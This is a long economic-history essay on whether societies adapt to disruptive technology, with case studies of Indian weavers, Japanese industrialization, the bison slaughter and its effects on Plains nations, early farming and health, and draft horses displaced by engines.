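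Nagar simulated an India with no foreign trade, which gives an idea of how much difference a tariff would have made. In 1860, before there were many Indian mills, India would have had about 3 million weavers instead of 2.4 million. In 1900 it actually had 2.9 million weavers. It would have had 3.2 million with mills but no trade, and 4.7 million with neither. Technology therefore accounts for at least 80 percent of the missing weaving jobs from 1880 on.

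This is a strong argument that protection could not have saved most of the hand trades once India had its own mills. It is weaker on whether trade or technology harmed them, because the two were hard to separate. The simulation assumes that a closed India would have had equally productive mills at the same date, which Nagar acknowledges is generous, since the actual mills got almost all their machinery from abroad. The simulation also does little to show whether a tariff in 1830 would have encouraged Indians to build mills sooner.

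Indian cotton mills grew without much protection. Imports fell from 64 percent of the cloth Indians used in 1880 to 31 percent in 1920, before India had high tariffs. In a working paper, Nagar (2025) thinks low productivity held the industry back more than British policy did, since Indian mill hands tended fewer machines than workers elsewhere. India did better in jute, the coarse fiber used for sacks, under the same government. Nagar attributes this to the fact that the gap in work intensity between British and Indian jute workers was smaller relative to the gap in their wages.

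### Japan without tariffs

Japan makes a useful comparison because it also lacked control of its tariffs. Under treaties that Western powers imposed from 1858, it could charge duties of only about 5 percent on most imports. It regained partial control in 1899 and full control in 1911. But nobody conquered Japan, and its own government decided nearly everything else.

In 1913 Japan produced 1.2 percent of the world's manufactures and India 1.1 percent, according to Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization*. Japan had about a sixth as many people, so it produced roughly six times as much per person. Its cotton industry started later than India's but soon exported yarn and then cloth, and eventually took over much of the Chinese market. A lack of tariffs alone therefore can't explain why India didn't industrialize further.

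Self-government probably helped Japan in other ways. Wendt notes in *400 Years of Decline?* that the state sent students abroad to find useful technology and that Japanese producers adapted Western machines to local conditions, as in silk reeling. In the 1890s the government removed its export duty on yarn and its import duty on raw cotton, which benefited the mills. But the small spinning mills it sponsored around 1880 mostly struggled, and the private Osaka mill that opened in 1883 became the model for the industry.

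The comparison can't show how much of the difference foreign rule caused. Japan was smaller, and it already had dense networks of merchants who organized rural textile work. By the time it opened to trade, it could also buy spinning machines that had taken Britain decades to develop. An independent India might have used its freedom as well as Japan did, or it might have blocked railways and cotton mills for political reasons, as China's rulers did for part of the nineteenth century.

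Japan succeeded as a nation, but its hand spinners also lost their work to mill yarn. Nagar roughly estimates that there were about a million of them before mechanization. Japanese cotton growing largely disappeared once the mills could import raw cotton duty-free. The new mill workers were mostly teenage girls from peasant villages, whose families received an advance on their wages. According to Wendt, they lived in guarded dormitories where conditions were poor and abuse was common. They had no vote in the government that had kept Japan independent, and Japanese women didn't gain one until 1945.

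## Plains peoples and the destruction of the bison

Lancashire's machines took customers from weavers in India, but on the Great Plains of North America, a new European way of tanning leather led to the destruction of the bison that whole nations lived on. Many of these nations had adapted so well to horses and firearms that they had dominated the middle of the continent. They could breed horses and buy guns from rival traders, but they had no such influence over the tanneries or the government that let hide hunters onto their land.

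### Horses and guns

Horses died out in North America thousands of years ago, and the Spanish brought them back. *Early dispersal of domestic horses into the Great Plains and northern Rockies* (Taylor, Librado and colleagues, 2023) used genetics and radiocarbon dating on old horse remains and found that horses had reached the central Plains by the first half of the seventeenth century, probably through trade between Native peoples. An older account, in University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Horse*, has them spreading widely across the Plains only after 1680, when the Pueblo peoples drove the Spanish out of New Mexico and acquired much of their livestock. Carlton Shield Chief Gover, a Pawnee archaeologist who co-authored the 2023 study, calls the horse a "technology" in an interview with Utah State University Extension.

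Before they had horses, Plains peoples used dogs to haul their belongings. A family with enough horses could own a bigger tipi, travel farther to hunt and trade, and bring old or sick relatives it might once have had to leave behind. Flores (1991), in *Bison Ecology and Bison Diplomacy*, counts almost three dozen Native groups that took up bison hunting on horseback between 1680 and 1880.

The Comanches probably gained the most from horses. As Hämäläinen writes in *The Rise and Fall of Plains Indian Horse Cultures*, they moved down from the Rocky Mountains in the early eighteenth century and fought the Apaches for the southern Plains. The Apaches had horses too, but they also farmed in the river valleys, where the Comanches wanted grass and water for their herds. The Apaches were easy to raid because they had to stay near their fields, and by the early 1760s the Comanches had pushed nearly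 all the Apache bands to the edges of the region. The Comanches then built a trading network that supplied horses and mules to much of the continent.

Guns also shifted power between nations. When mounted Shoshones pushed into Blackfoot hunting grounds, the Blackfeet obtained guns through neighbors who dealt with British and French traders, and by the 1770s the Shoshones were in retreat. In the same decade, Spanish settlers at Taos found that the Comanches were the region's only suppliers of guns and ammunition, according to the Los Angeles Times review *When Native Americans were arms dealers* (2016). No Plains nation made its own firearms, but Silverman argues in *Thundersticks*, the book under review, that depending on outsiders for guns never stopped Native peoples from resisting. The Blackfeet and Lakotas remained formidably armed until the United States subjugated them.

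Not everyone gained from horses. An average Comanche or Kiowa family in the early nineteenth century had about 35 horses and mules, but most families on the colder northern Plains had one to five, too few for a fully mounted life. Rich Blackfoot men lent horses to poor hunters and took at least half of the bison robes in return. These rich men also married many wives, some of whom owned little and did much of the heavy work of preparing robes for sale. Smallpox and other diseases killed a great many people in the same period, especially in the crowded farming villages along the Missouri River.

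Horses also competed with bison for winter grazing. Hämäläinen thinks this competition and heavy hunting had seriously depleted the herds of the Texas Plains by the 1830s. Farther north, the Lakotas had smaller horse herds and were still hunting well in the 1860s. A Lakota of that time would have had good evidence for the argument from past adaptation, because his people had taken up the horse late and become the strongest power on the northern Plains.

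### How a tanning method emptied the Plains

North America had 25 to 30 million bison in the sixteenth century. Settlers took more than a hundred years to eliminate them east of the Mississippi, and 10 to 15 million remained on the Great Plains in the 1860s. Hunters killed nearly all of these in little more than ten years. In *Buffalo Hunt* (2011), the economist M. Scott Taylor attributes the speed to a new tanning method, a price that stayed steady however many hides reached the market, and the lack of any limit on hunting.

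Native women had long tanned bison skins, but the work was laborious and nobody had a cheap commercial method. Tanners in England and Germany found one in about 1870 or 1871. A hunter named George "Hodoo" Brown remembered complaining in May 1871 that his bison meat was spoiling before he could sell it. When other hunters suggested taking the skins instead, he asked, "What the devil would I do with the hides?" They told him that a dealer in Leavenworth, Kansas, would buy them.

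The leather was thick and tough, which suited it to army boots and the belts that drove factory machinery. Taylor found buffalo products in English trade directories, including advertisements from Manchester, although "buffalo" in a Victorian directory could also mean the Asian water buffalo.

Taylor's model shows why so many hunters came and then left so quickly. A hunter of skill $\alpha$ earns $p\alpha S$, where $p$ is the value of a dead bison and $S$ is the size of the herd. He hunts if he can earn at least $w$, the wage in another job, so the least skilled person who bothers to hunt has skill

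$$\alpha^* = \frac{w}{pS}$$

When hides became valuable, $p$ jumped and $\alpha^*$ fell, so people who would never have hunted for meat joined in. By Taylor's rough figures, a good crew of four could take in $4,500 a month before expenses, compared with about $200 for four ranch hands. As the herd shrank, $\alpha^*$ rose again and the weaker hunters gave up, but the best ones carried on longer than they would have at the old price. If $p$ triples, they can profitably hunt a herd a third the size of the smallest they would have hunted before.

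Bison leather competed with cattle leather from all over the world, and even in the peak year of 1875 bison made up only 3 or 4 percent of world hide exports. The glut of bison hides therefore did little to lower the price, whereas in a small market it would have led some hunters to quit. Taylor estimates that hunters received $2.81 a hide in 1871 and $2.43 in 1881, based on general hide prices because few quotations for bison survive. The steady price also meant that buyers had no warning when bison were running out.

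### Counting hides in the trade statistics

Nobody recorded how many bison the hunters killed. Colonel Richard Dodge, who made the best-known early estimate, got figures for the hides carried from 1872 to 1874 from only one of the three main railways in the area. He tripled those figures to cover the other two, then added an allowance for dead bison whose hides never reached a train. His total was a little over three million bison killed.

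Taylor used trade statistics instead. He converted the value of American hide exports into a number of hides, then subtracted an estimated number of cattle hides. Since there was no bison hide trade in 1870, that year's exports must have been cattle hides, and they amounted to 1 percent of the cattle slaughtered. By 1886 the bison were gone and the share was 1.7 percent. Taylor assumed the share rose steadily between those years and counted any exports above that line as bison. His total is almost six million hides, or nearly nine million dead animals once waste is included. About five million of the hides came from the southern herd.

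He checked this against import records from Britain and France, which had the new tanning method, and Canada, which apparently didn't. During the southern slaughter of 1872 to 1879, the American share of raw hide imports into Britain and France rose by nearly 5 percentage points, from about half a percent, but it did not rise in the same way in Canada. The Canadian comparison adds little, because over 90 percent of Canada's imported hides already came from the United States, leaving little room for an increase. But the jump in Britain and France is hard to explain without bison. If European armies had simply needed more leather, imports from other countries should have risen too.

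If there were initially 10 to 15 million bison, the export trade accounts for between 60 and 90 percent of them. Other causes could have played only a fairly small part.

### Railways, soldiers and drought

Railways carried hides and brought in hunters, but their arrival doesn't explain when the slaughter began in the south. The Union Pacific had reached Cheyenne, Wyoming, by 1867, four or five years before it started. Most of the hides that reached New York in the late 1870s came by ship or boat. In the north, the railway reached Montana just as the hunt took off in 1881, so it may have mattered more there.

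Many historians blame the destruction of the bison on the US Army, which was fighting the Plains nations and knew that they depended on the animals. Taylor points out that nobody has found an order to exterminate the herds, and that the recorded killings by soldiers involve tens or hundreds of bison, not millions. But according to Hämäläinen, soldiers protected and supplied the hide hunters who destroyed the herds in Comanche and Kiowa territory by 1874.

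There is also good evidence that the government chose not to stop the slaughter. In 1874 Congress passed a bill to restrict the hunting of female bison, but President Ulysses Grant let it lapse by not signing it. His Secretary of the Interior, Columbus Delano, had written the year before that he "would not seriously regret the total disappearance of the buffalo", because it would push Native people into farming. The government did protect other animals, limiting the hunting of Alaskan fur seals to 100,000 a year. Policing the whole Plains would have been much harder, but Taylor suggests that a tax on hide exports, collected at the ports, could have protected the bison instead.

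In *The Destruction of the Bison* (2000), Isenberg puts more weight on drought, cold, predators and competition from other grazing animals. These had probably thinned the herds before 1870, but they can't easily explain why so many hides reached Europe in the following decade. In Canada, Native hunters and Métis hunters, who were of mixed Native and European descent, eliminated a smaller herd by 1879 without American hide hunters. They hunted to feed themselves and to supply traders with robes and dried meat. So bison could disappear without the new tanning method, but the Canadian hunts had been growing since the 1820s.

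### What happened to the people

By the early 1880s the bison were gone, other game was scarce, and government rations were inadequate or nonexistent. People ate their horses and mules, and some collected bison bones from the prairie to sell as fertilizer.

Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2024), in *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes*, measured the slaughter's effects from the 1880s to the present. They classed a nation as exposed if its ancestral land overlapped with the bison's range in 1870 and a Smithsonian reference work listed bison among its main foods. The overlap identifies nations whose land lost its bison within two decades. The food record excludes peoples who lived among bison without relying on them, such as the Mandans, who mostly farmed and traded for meat. Feir and colleagues then compared the exposed nations with Native nations that had never depended on bison.

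| Outcome | People measured | Difference for bison nations |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Born after 1886, compared with earlier cohorts | 2 to 3 cm lost |
| Share of children surviving | Mothers born after the slaughter began, in 1900 | 15.5 points lower |
| Reporting an occupation | Men aged 20 to 65, in 1900 | 19 points lower |
| Income per person | Reservation residents, 1945–2019 | 25 percent lower |

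The anthropologist Franz Boas and his team measured the heights around the 1890s. Among people born before 1870, members of bison nations were about 2.7 centimeters taller than other Native Americans. Feir and colleagues used the same kind of comparison as the study of telephone cutovers, but they compared nations instead of cities and treated people born after 1886 as the affected group. The cutoff is three years after the last hunts because pemmican, a mixture of dried meat, fat and berries, could keep that long. After allowing for age and for factors such as war and railways, they found that bison nations had lost nearly the whole height advantage.

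Anyone born after 1886 was at most 17 when Boas's team finished, so this result describes children who were short for their age, and some of them may have caught up later. But if the weakest children had already died, the survivors' heights understate the damage.

Child deaths are probably the most serious item in the table. Census takers in 1900 asked mothers how many children they had borne and how many were still alive, and the difference of 15.5 percentage points is roughly one extra death for every six or seven births. Children born in these nations after the bison were gone were also about nine points more likely to be girls. Boys are more fragile before and just after birth, so a shortage of boys suggests that their mothers were malnourished. These comparisons use a single census, so they can't show whether the gaps existed before the slaughter, but they are consistent with the height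 data and with reports of hunger at the time.

The income gap was about $3,100 a year in 2010 dollars, on reservations where the average income was about $11,800. An earlier working paper by Feir and colleagues put the gap at 28 percent. The gap did not narrow between 1945 and 2019, and it remained when they accounted for poor farmland, the Dust Bowl of the 1930s, tribal self-government, and the Dawes Act of 1887, which broke up reservation land into individual plots.

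### Why the gap lasted

People can usually move away or find other work when an industry collapses, but for decades Plains peoples could do little of either. They generally needed a government agent's permission to leave the reservation. A 1924 law gave freedom of movement to those born after it, but Congress didn't confirm that freedom for everyone until 1940. Some wanted to raise cattle, which suited their skills and land, but they met resistance from agents or couldn't get loans. Many became farmers instead because the Bureau of Indian Affairs would pay for farming.

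By 1930, men from bison nations were as likely to work in agriculture as other Native men, but less likely to work in manufacturing, mining or construction. Feir and colleagues think access to credit made much of the difference. Bison nations whose reservations were farther from a bank in 1870 had more men in farming by 1930, and their incomes were lower even a century later. The pattern held when the researchers compared places equally far from a large town. Nations that lost more local banks in the Great Depression also did worse.

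The evidence on banks is suggestive, but a nearby bank may not have lent to Native customers, and banks tend to open where business prospects are already good. The white population also grew more slowly in former bison country after 1890. Feir and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the bison, but few white settlers had lived by hunting them, and the dry Plains may have offered fewer opportunities to everyone. The evidence that people couldn't move is more straightforward, because the restrictions were official policy.

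Feir and colleagues also argue that the speed of the loss mattered. That seems likely, since English bootmakers had sixty years to adjust and the Plains nations had about ten. But their main comparison leaves out nations that lost their bison gradually, so it doesn't test whether a slower decline would have been less harmful.

### Who gained and who lost

For the United States as a whole, the slaughter hardly counts as a loss, because it helped open the Plains to ranchers and settlers and the people it hurt were too few to affect the national average. Native Americans of all nations made up well under 1 percent of the population in 1900. Yet the hide trade was wasteful even on commercial terms. At the export prices Taylor uses, six million hides were worth only a little over $20 million. Taylor calculates that a herd of 7.5 million could have supported a kill of 750,000 a year indefinitely.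 Hunters who kept to that limit would have killed nine million bison in twelve years, about as many as the export trade did, without destroying the herd. Ranchers might eventually have wanted the grass for cattle, but that didn't require wiping out the herd in a decade.

The bison nations survived as peoples, but they lost many children, most of their livelihood, and much of their control over where and how they lived. The Crow chief Plenty Coups said that when the buffalo went away "the hearts of my people fell to the ground", a kind of loss that income data can't measure.

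Their descendants probably live longer and have more goods than people did in 1900. But unlike the invented town of weavers, these reservations have not regained over the generations what their ancestors lost relative to other Native nations. The income figures do, however, leave out anyone who moved away and prospered.

### Technology or conquest?

The new tanning method explains when the bison were destroyed and much of why it happened so quickly. Without it, the herds would probably have kept shrinking, as they had in Texas and Canada, but the Plains nations would have had more time. They might have used that time to build up cattle herds, as many had already done with horses.

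But the method could destroy the herds only because hunters could go wherever they liked, which was a result of politics. In the late 1860s several nations had signed treaties that gave up large areas of land in return for exclusive rights to hunt bison, among other things. The United States did not enforce those rights. If it had, the nations could have limited the kill or sold the hides themselves.

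The northern herd is the best evidence that Sioux resistance protected the bison better than the treaties did. Its hides, like those of the southern herd, were worth money from 1871, but hide hunters came in large numbers only after the army had defeated the Sioux, around 1881. Distance and the lack of a railway also delayed the hunters, so armed resistance may not account for the whole ten-year delay.

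Tanning explains even less of the poverty that followed. Government agents kept people on reservations and steered them into farming long after the hide trade had ended. The 25 percent income gap doesn't measure the full harm of conquest, because the United States had also conquered the nations in the comparison group.

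## The first farmers and the human species

Farming eventually changed how nearly everyone lived, so here we can ask whether the species as a whole adapted. It began about 12,000 years ago in the Fertile Crescent, an arc of land in southwest Asia, and people in several other parts of the world later invented it independently. Common estimates put the world's population at around five million before farming. Today it is more than eight billion, and nearly everyone lives on farmed food. But early farmers often seem to have been less healthy than foragers, people who live by hunting, fishing and gathering. In much of Europe, the foragers largely disappeared.

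### More food and more children

Foragers can eat only a small part of what grows around them. Farmers clear the rest and plant crops, so the same land feeds many more people. Farmers also had more children, probably because settled mothers didn't have to carry infants from camp to camp and could wean them earlier by feeding them cereals. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* describes the most systematic study of the subject, in which Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel compared 200 cemeteries. He estimated that in the Levant, on the eastern Mediterranean, births per woman over a full reproductive life rose from 4.5 to 10. Ten is about as high as demographers have recorded for any population, so the real figure may well have been lower.

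Bones can reveal birth rates because a growing population has many children and therefore buries many. *A new method for estimating growth and fertility rates using age-at-death ratios* gives the usual measure, which is the number of people who died between the ages of 5 and 19 divided by the number who died at 5 or older. It also lists signs of a rise in fertility in Europe, the Levant, East and Southeast Asia, and North and Central America. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, checked the European cemeteries against radiocarbon dates, assuming that more people leave more datable remains. Both the cemeteries and the dates showed faster growth after farming arrived.

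*Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* summarizes Bocquet-Appel's two-stage theory of population in the Neolithic, or New Stone Age, the period of the first farmers. At first the population grew by 1 to 2 percent a year, doubling every 35 to 70 years. Then deaths caught up with births and growth stopped. Infants suffered most, from new diseases, water and food fouled by sewage, a poorer diet and less breastfeeding. Early weaning let mothers conceive again sooner but also endangered their babies.

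A population can grow while its children become less likely to survive, if women have more births. As a rough calculation, a population with 4.5 births per woman holds steady if about 44 percent of children live to become parents. With 10 births per woman, it holds steady at 20 percent and grows by about 1 percent a year at 26 percent, if a generation lasts 25 years. A child's chance of growing up could thus have fallen by two fifths, from 44 to 26 percent, during a population boom.

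Such booms can't have lasted long, because growth of 1 percent a year multiplies a population about 145 times in five centuries. The world had perhaps 200 to 300 million people two thousand years ago, which implies that the population had grown by less than 0.05 percent a year on average since farming began, with births barely exceeding deaths for most of that time.

### Were the first farmers less healthy?

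Illness and hunger in childhood can leave pits in the skull and eye sockets and grooves in the tooth enamel, and can reduce adult height. Researchers in the 1980s found that people generally became shorter and had more bone disease after they took up farming. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, later work has mostly confirmed this, though in a few places height did not fall or even rose slightly. The review attributes the decline in health to a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine, and infections that spread in permanent settlements. Outside Europe, *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* reports that teeth from the period when farming emerged in India also show interrupted growth.

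The dates only loosely fit the popular idea that livestock made early farmers sick. According to *Paleopathology Meets Public Health*, diseases that people catch from animals first appear in ancient human DNA about 6,500 years ago. That is roughly two thousand years after farmers entered Europe, though earlier infections may have left no trace that geneticists can find.

Height also depends heavily on genes, and Europe's first farmers mostly descended from immigrants. If they were shorter than the foragers before them, they may just have come from a shorter population. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the two explanations. They collected 167 prehistoric Europeans, 67 women and 100 men, for whom they had both DNA and a height estimated from the long bones. They gave each person a genetic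 height score, which adds up the small effects of many gene variants as measured in living Europeans. Their model was in essence

$$h_i = a + b\,g_i + c\,s_i + e_i$$

where $h$ is a person's height, $g$ the genetic score, $s$ the person's sex, and $e$ the remainder, meaning how much taller or shorter the person was than the rest of the model predicts. If farming stunted people, farmers should have a lower average $e$ than foragers.

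| Period | People | Women's height | Men's height | $e$ compared with Neolithic people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before farming | 23 | 157.3 cm | 168.6 cm | +3.8 cm |
| Neolithic | 46 | 151.0 cm | 164.5 cm | – |
| Copper Age | 60 | 154.8 cm | 165.5 cm | +2.0 cm |
| Bronze Age | 31 | 155.6 cm | 167.3 cm | +2.7 cm |
| Iron Age | 7 | 158.2 cm | 165.8 cm | +3.3 cm |

Neolithic people were 3.8 centimeters shorter, relative to their genetic scores, than people who lived before farming. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 4 percent of the time. The comparison includes only 23 foragers. The oldest of the 46 Neolithic people lived about 1,500 years after farmers first reached Europe, so many of them were not, strictly speaking, first farmers.

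The genetic score is a bigger weakness. It explained only about 8 percent of the variation in height, whereas genes explain around 80 percent in many modern populations. The farmers could have carried variants for shortness that the score missed. When Marciniak and colleagues added measures of overall ancestry to the model, the gap shrank to 2.8 centimeters, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 12 percent of the time. The gap between Neolithic people and later ones fell from 2.2 centimeters to 0.4. The researchers point out that this version partly counts the genetic effect twice, so the true gaps may lie between the two sets of estimates.

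Newer work has mostly made the effect look smaller. *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence* (Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues, 2025) studied 659 people with both DNA and a measured thighbone, about four times as many as Marciniak and colleagues had. It found that farmers were only modestly shorter than the foragers before them, and that genes accounted for at least part of the difference. It also found that a gene variant that lets adults digest milk made ancient people noticeably taller, although it has no such effect today. This suggests that food still limited how tall many of them grew.

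Geneticists disagree about whether Europe's foragers were genetically tall. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found that they were, and that predicted height dropped sharply when farming arrived. Cox, Nicklisch and colleagues, in *Socio-cultural practices may have affected sex differences in stature*, found that western foragers ranked lowest or highest of all the populations they compared, depending on how the genetic score for height was calculated. Claims based on such scores about how tall foragers "should" have been therefore call for great caution.

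Cox and colleagues got firmer results by comparing early farmers with one another. In the northern part of central Europe, near the limit of good farmland, over half the people had grooves in their tooth enamel, compared with about a fifth farther south. Northern women's thighbones were about 2 centimeters shorter than southern women's, but the men's hardly differed. Boys and girls had similar genetic scores and similar signs of stress, so the researchers suspect that these communities helped boys recover and neglected girls. This inference from bones suggests that even one farming culture may have treated its members very unequally.

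It seems likely that farming made early European farmers somewhat shorter, probably by a few centimeters at most, and that the effect varied a lot by place. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that diet and growth in the central Mediterranean changed for millennia both before and after farming arrived, so farming can't have been the only cause of these changes.

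Recovery was slow where it happened at all. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 skeletons from central and southeastern Europe and found stunted growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual improvement. Milk helped in some regions. But the University of Tübingen's *Stature reveals trends from 7,000 years of economic history* (2026) covers 18,457 skeletons from Europe and Asia and describes a second decline in height in Europe from the early Middle Ages to the end of the nineteenth century. The average height of Chinese women fell fairly steadily, from 157 centimeters seven thousand years ago to 148 in the nineteenth century.

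Jörg Baten, one of the Tübingen researchers, gives the example of the better rice varieties that China adopted in the eleventh century. The new rice kept the empire powerful, but people had more children, and each person had less food, especially protein. If a valley's harvest grows tenfold and its population twelvefold, each person has a sixth less to eat. In preindustrial England, wages fell in much the same way as the population grew.

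### What happened to the foragers

In southwest Asia, many foragers became farmers themselves. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* reports that the first farmers of Iran differed genetically from those of the Aegean. This suggests that neighboring peoples took up farming, rather than one people spreading everywhere.

In Europe, by contrast, farmers from the Aegean and western Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, began moving in about 8,600 years ago. *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* describes a "great divide" running from the Black Sea to the Baltic. West of it, ancestry shifted largely from local forager to Anatolian when farming arrived, and the newcomers took about three thousand years to get from the Balkans to Denmark. People east of the divide mostly went on foraging, with no comparable shift in ancestry for a long time.

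Few western foragers seem to have learned farming from their new neighbors. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* simulated different combinations of migration and learning, and concluded that migration and replacement accounted for nearly all of farming's spread. The two populations did mix. Neolithic Europeans of mixed descent had about 80 percent farmer and 20 percent forager ancestry, according to *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe*, and the forager share rose over time as farming communities absorbed the remaining foragers. Cox and colleagues found 11 percent forager ancestry in early Mediterranean farmers but only 1 percent in northern central Europe.

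Individuals could have quite different fates. Most of Denmark's foragers vanish from the genetic record when farming begins, but a man buried at Dragsholm had forager ancestry, a farmer's diet and farmers' grave goods. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* explains that he had evidently joined the newcomers. Delaryd (2026), in *Skelett vittnar om jordbrukets intåg i Skandinavien*, describes three Scandinavian skeletons from the same transition, which indicate that some people adapted and others kept their old traditions.

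DNA can show that one population replaced another, but not whether it did so by violence, disease or sheer numbers. Population growth alone could have had a large effect. If equal numbers of farmers and foragers had met, and the farming population had grown by 1 percent a year while the foraging population stayed level, farmers would have outnumbered foragers four to one after about 140 years. This could have happened without any killing, although the farmers would have needed more and more of the foragers' land.

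In Scandinavia, the farming communities themselves disappeared after roughly a thousand years, and people with ancestry from the grasslands of eastern Europe and western Asia took their place, according to *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin*. Farming continued, since the newcomers also kept livestock and grew crops.

### Diamond's "worst mistake" and the replies

In *The Worst Mistake In The History Of The Human Race* (1987), the geographer Jared Diamond called farming "in many ways a catastrophe from which we have never recovered". He relied largely on skeletal evidence of malnutrition and disease. He also blamed farming for despotism and for inequality between classes and between the sexes.

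Part of the skeletal evidence is ambiguous because of what anthropologists call the osteological paradox. A child who dies quickly of an infection has no marks on the bones, while one who survives it for years may have them, so more damaged skeletons can mean that more people survived illness. Higher birth rates also mean that a growing population buries more young people, so the average age at death in its cemeteries can fall even if nobody's chances of survival get worse. In the data from Marciniak and colleagues, signs of childhood stress barely predicted who was short, and 12 of 13 Bronze Age people had at least one sign although heights had largely recovered by then, which gives some reason for caution. But early deaths can also hide harm, as they may have done in the height data for the bison nations.

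Equitable Growth's *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race?* accepts that farming brought more inequality and domination but declines to say whether life got better or worse overall. Foragers may have been just as violent, and farmers at least had fixed homes and neighbors they would meet again. This seems a fair objection to treating the forager past as idyllic, though it does little to answer the evidence on diet.

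Another reply is that farming allowed many more people to exist. Freethought Blogs' *Agriculture was a mistake…except to the 7 billion people who wouldn't exist* (2016) criticizes Diamond for never defining "mistake" or saying what a successful species would look like. Most people alive today can hardly wish that farming had never happened, because without it they would not have been born. But that doesn't mean the first farmers lived well. If every additional life counts as a gain, doubling the population could be an improvement even if everyone went hungrier.

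Reasonable people could therefore reach different verdicts on farming. Someone who judges by population size would call it humanity's greatest success. Someone who asks how a typical person lived would find a modest loss in many places for thousands of years. Someone who asks about the foraging peoples of western Europe would find that they mostly ceased to exist as peoples, although they left some descendants.

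The best argument against Diamond is probably that farming eventually made cities, science and modern medicine possible, and these have given most people much longer lives than foragers had. But most of that improvement came in the last two centuries, more than 400 generations after the first harvests. This was a far longer wait than in the Industrial Revolution, when the unlucky cohorts could at least hope that their grandchildren would benefit.

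### A change that nobody chose

"Mistake" also implies that somebody made a decision. *Human-Plant Coevolution* models the origin of farming as a feedback loop. People's use of plants gradually favors the more useful ones, better plants support more people, and the growing population strains the food supply, giving people a reason to tend plants more intensively. Each step could make sense to the people who took it without anyone comparing a forager's life with a farmer's.

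Going back to foraging would soon have been impossible. Once a valley held ten times as many people as wild food could support, most of them would have starved without their fields. Foragers who preferred their own way of life might not have been able to keep it either, if growing numbers of farmers wanted the land. Humanity as a whole had no way to decide together whether to farm, so it makes little sense to praise or blame the species for the result, though we can still judge whether it was good, and for whom.

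Some people learned to cope, like the man at Dragsholm, but the species adapted partly through natural selection. The gene for digesting milk, for example, spread through dairying regions because people without it left fewer surviving children. It is therefore also misleading to say that the species "adapted" as though all its members had learned to cope.

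## Draft horses and the engine

Draft horses are the standard counterexample to the argument from past adaptation. For most of the nineteenth century, engines took over one kind of horse work after another, yet the number of working horses kept rising. Then cars, trucks and tractors arrived, and American farms lost nearly nine tenths of their horses and mules within about forty years. Writers on AI disagree about whether human workers are now roughly where horses were in 1900. The answer depends largely on why demand for horses lasted so long and then fell.

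### What the census shows

The animal counts below come from *Horses and Mules*, a table of census figures from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). In *Reshaping the Landscape*, Olmstead and Rhode (2001) estimated how much of the pulling power on farms came from tractors.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Tractors' share of pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 million | – |
| 1860 | 7.4 million | – |
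| 1880 | 12.2 million | – |
| 1900 | 21.5 million | – |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 88% |
| 1959 | 2.9 million | 97% (1960) |

The number of horses and mules on farms grew fivefold between 1840 and 1900, a little faster than the human population, which grew about four and a half times. With city animals included, USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925) puts the total for 1900 at about 24 million, or 5.5 times the 1840 count, so the sixfold growth given in some accounts is slightly too high. The number on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and had dropped by 89 percent by 1960. Horses began to decline before mules, probably because mules worked mainly in the South, where farmers were slow to buy tractors. *Less Horses*, a wartime newspaper item, dates the peak for horses to 1915 and for mules to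 1925.

In *Horses*, a five-minute talk he posted in December 2025, Andy Jones said that 90 percent of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The census shows a fall of 60 percent, with or without mules. Horses alone fell from 13.5 million to 5.4 million, according to USDA's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups*. A fall of nearly 90 percent took about forty years, from 1920 to 1959.

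City horses fit Jones's description much better. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates that the number of non-farm horses fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925, a drop of 89 percent.

Jones argues that engines improved steadily for two centuries but caught up with horses suddenly. He hopes people will get "the two decades that horses did". Farm horses had about four decades, although horse breeders foresaw the decline much earlier than the census totals suggest.

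### Why railways needed horses and tractors didn't

Steam engines were heavy, and most of them ran on rails or stood in one place. On farms they threshed grain and did a little plowing, but *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* notes that draft animals still provided most of the power in 1900. Steam did replace some horses on the roads. In early 1830, just before the railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester, 29 coaches a day ran between the two cities. By 1833 there was one. But horses still had to carry passengers and goods to and from the stations. By the historian F. M. L. Thompson's figures, the number of horses working in English transport roughly quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Cheap rail travel raised demand for the short trips that trains couldn't make, much as cheap yarn had once raised the pay of hand-loom weavers.

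In the United States, much of the growth came from settlement. The states from Minnesota and the Dakotas down to Kansas and Missouri had 0.2 million horses and mules in 1840 and 6.2 million in 1900, while New England went from 0.27 million to 0.39 million. Railways helped to open the new farmland by carrying its grain to market, but settlers would have needed horses even without railways. The fivefold rise therefore shows that steam didn't stop horse numbers from growing, but it is poor evidence of how much steam contributed to that growth. *The Decline and Fall of the Horse*, an abstract for a business history conference, also points to cheaper feed, housing and care.

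The gasoline engine was small enough to go nearly everywhere a horse could. Trucks took over the trips to and from railway stations that horses had still been making, and no new stage of the journey needed a horse.

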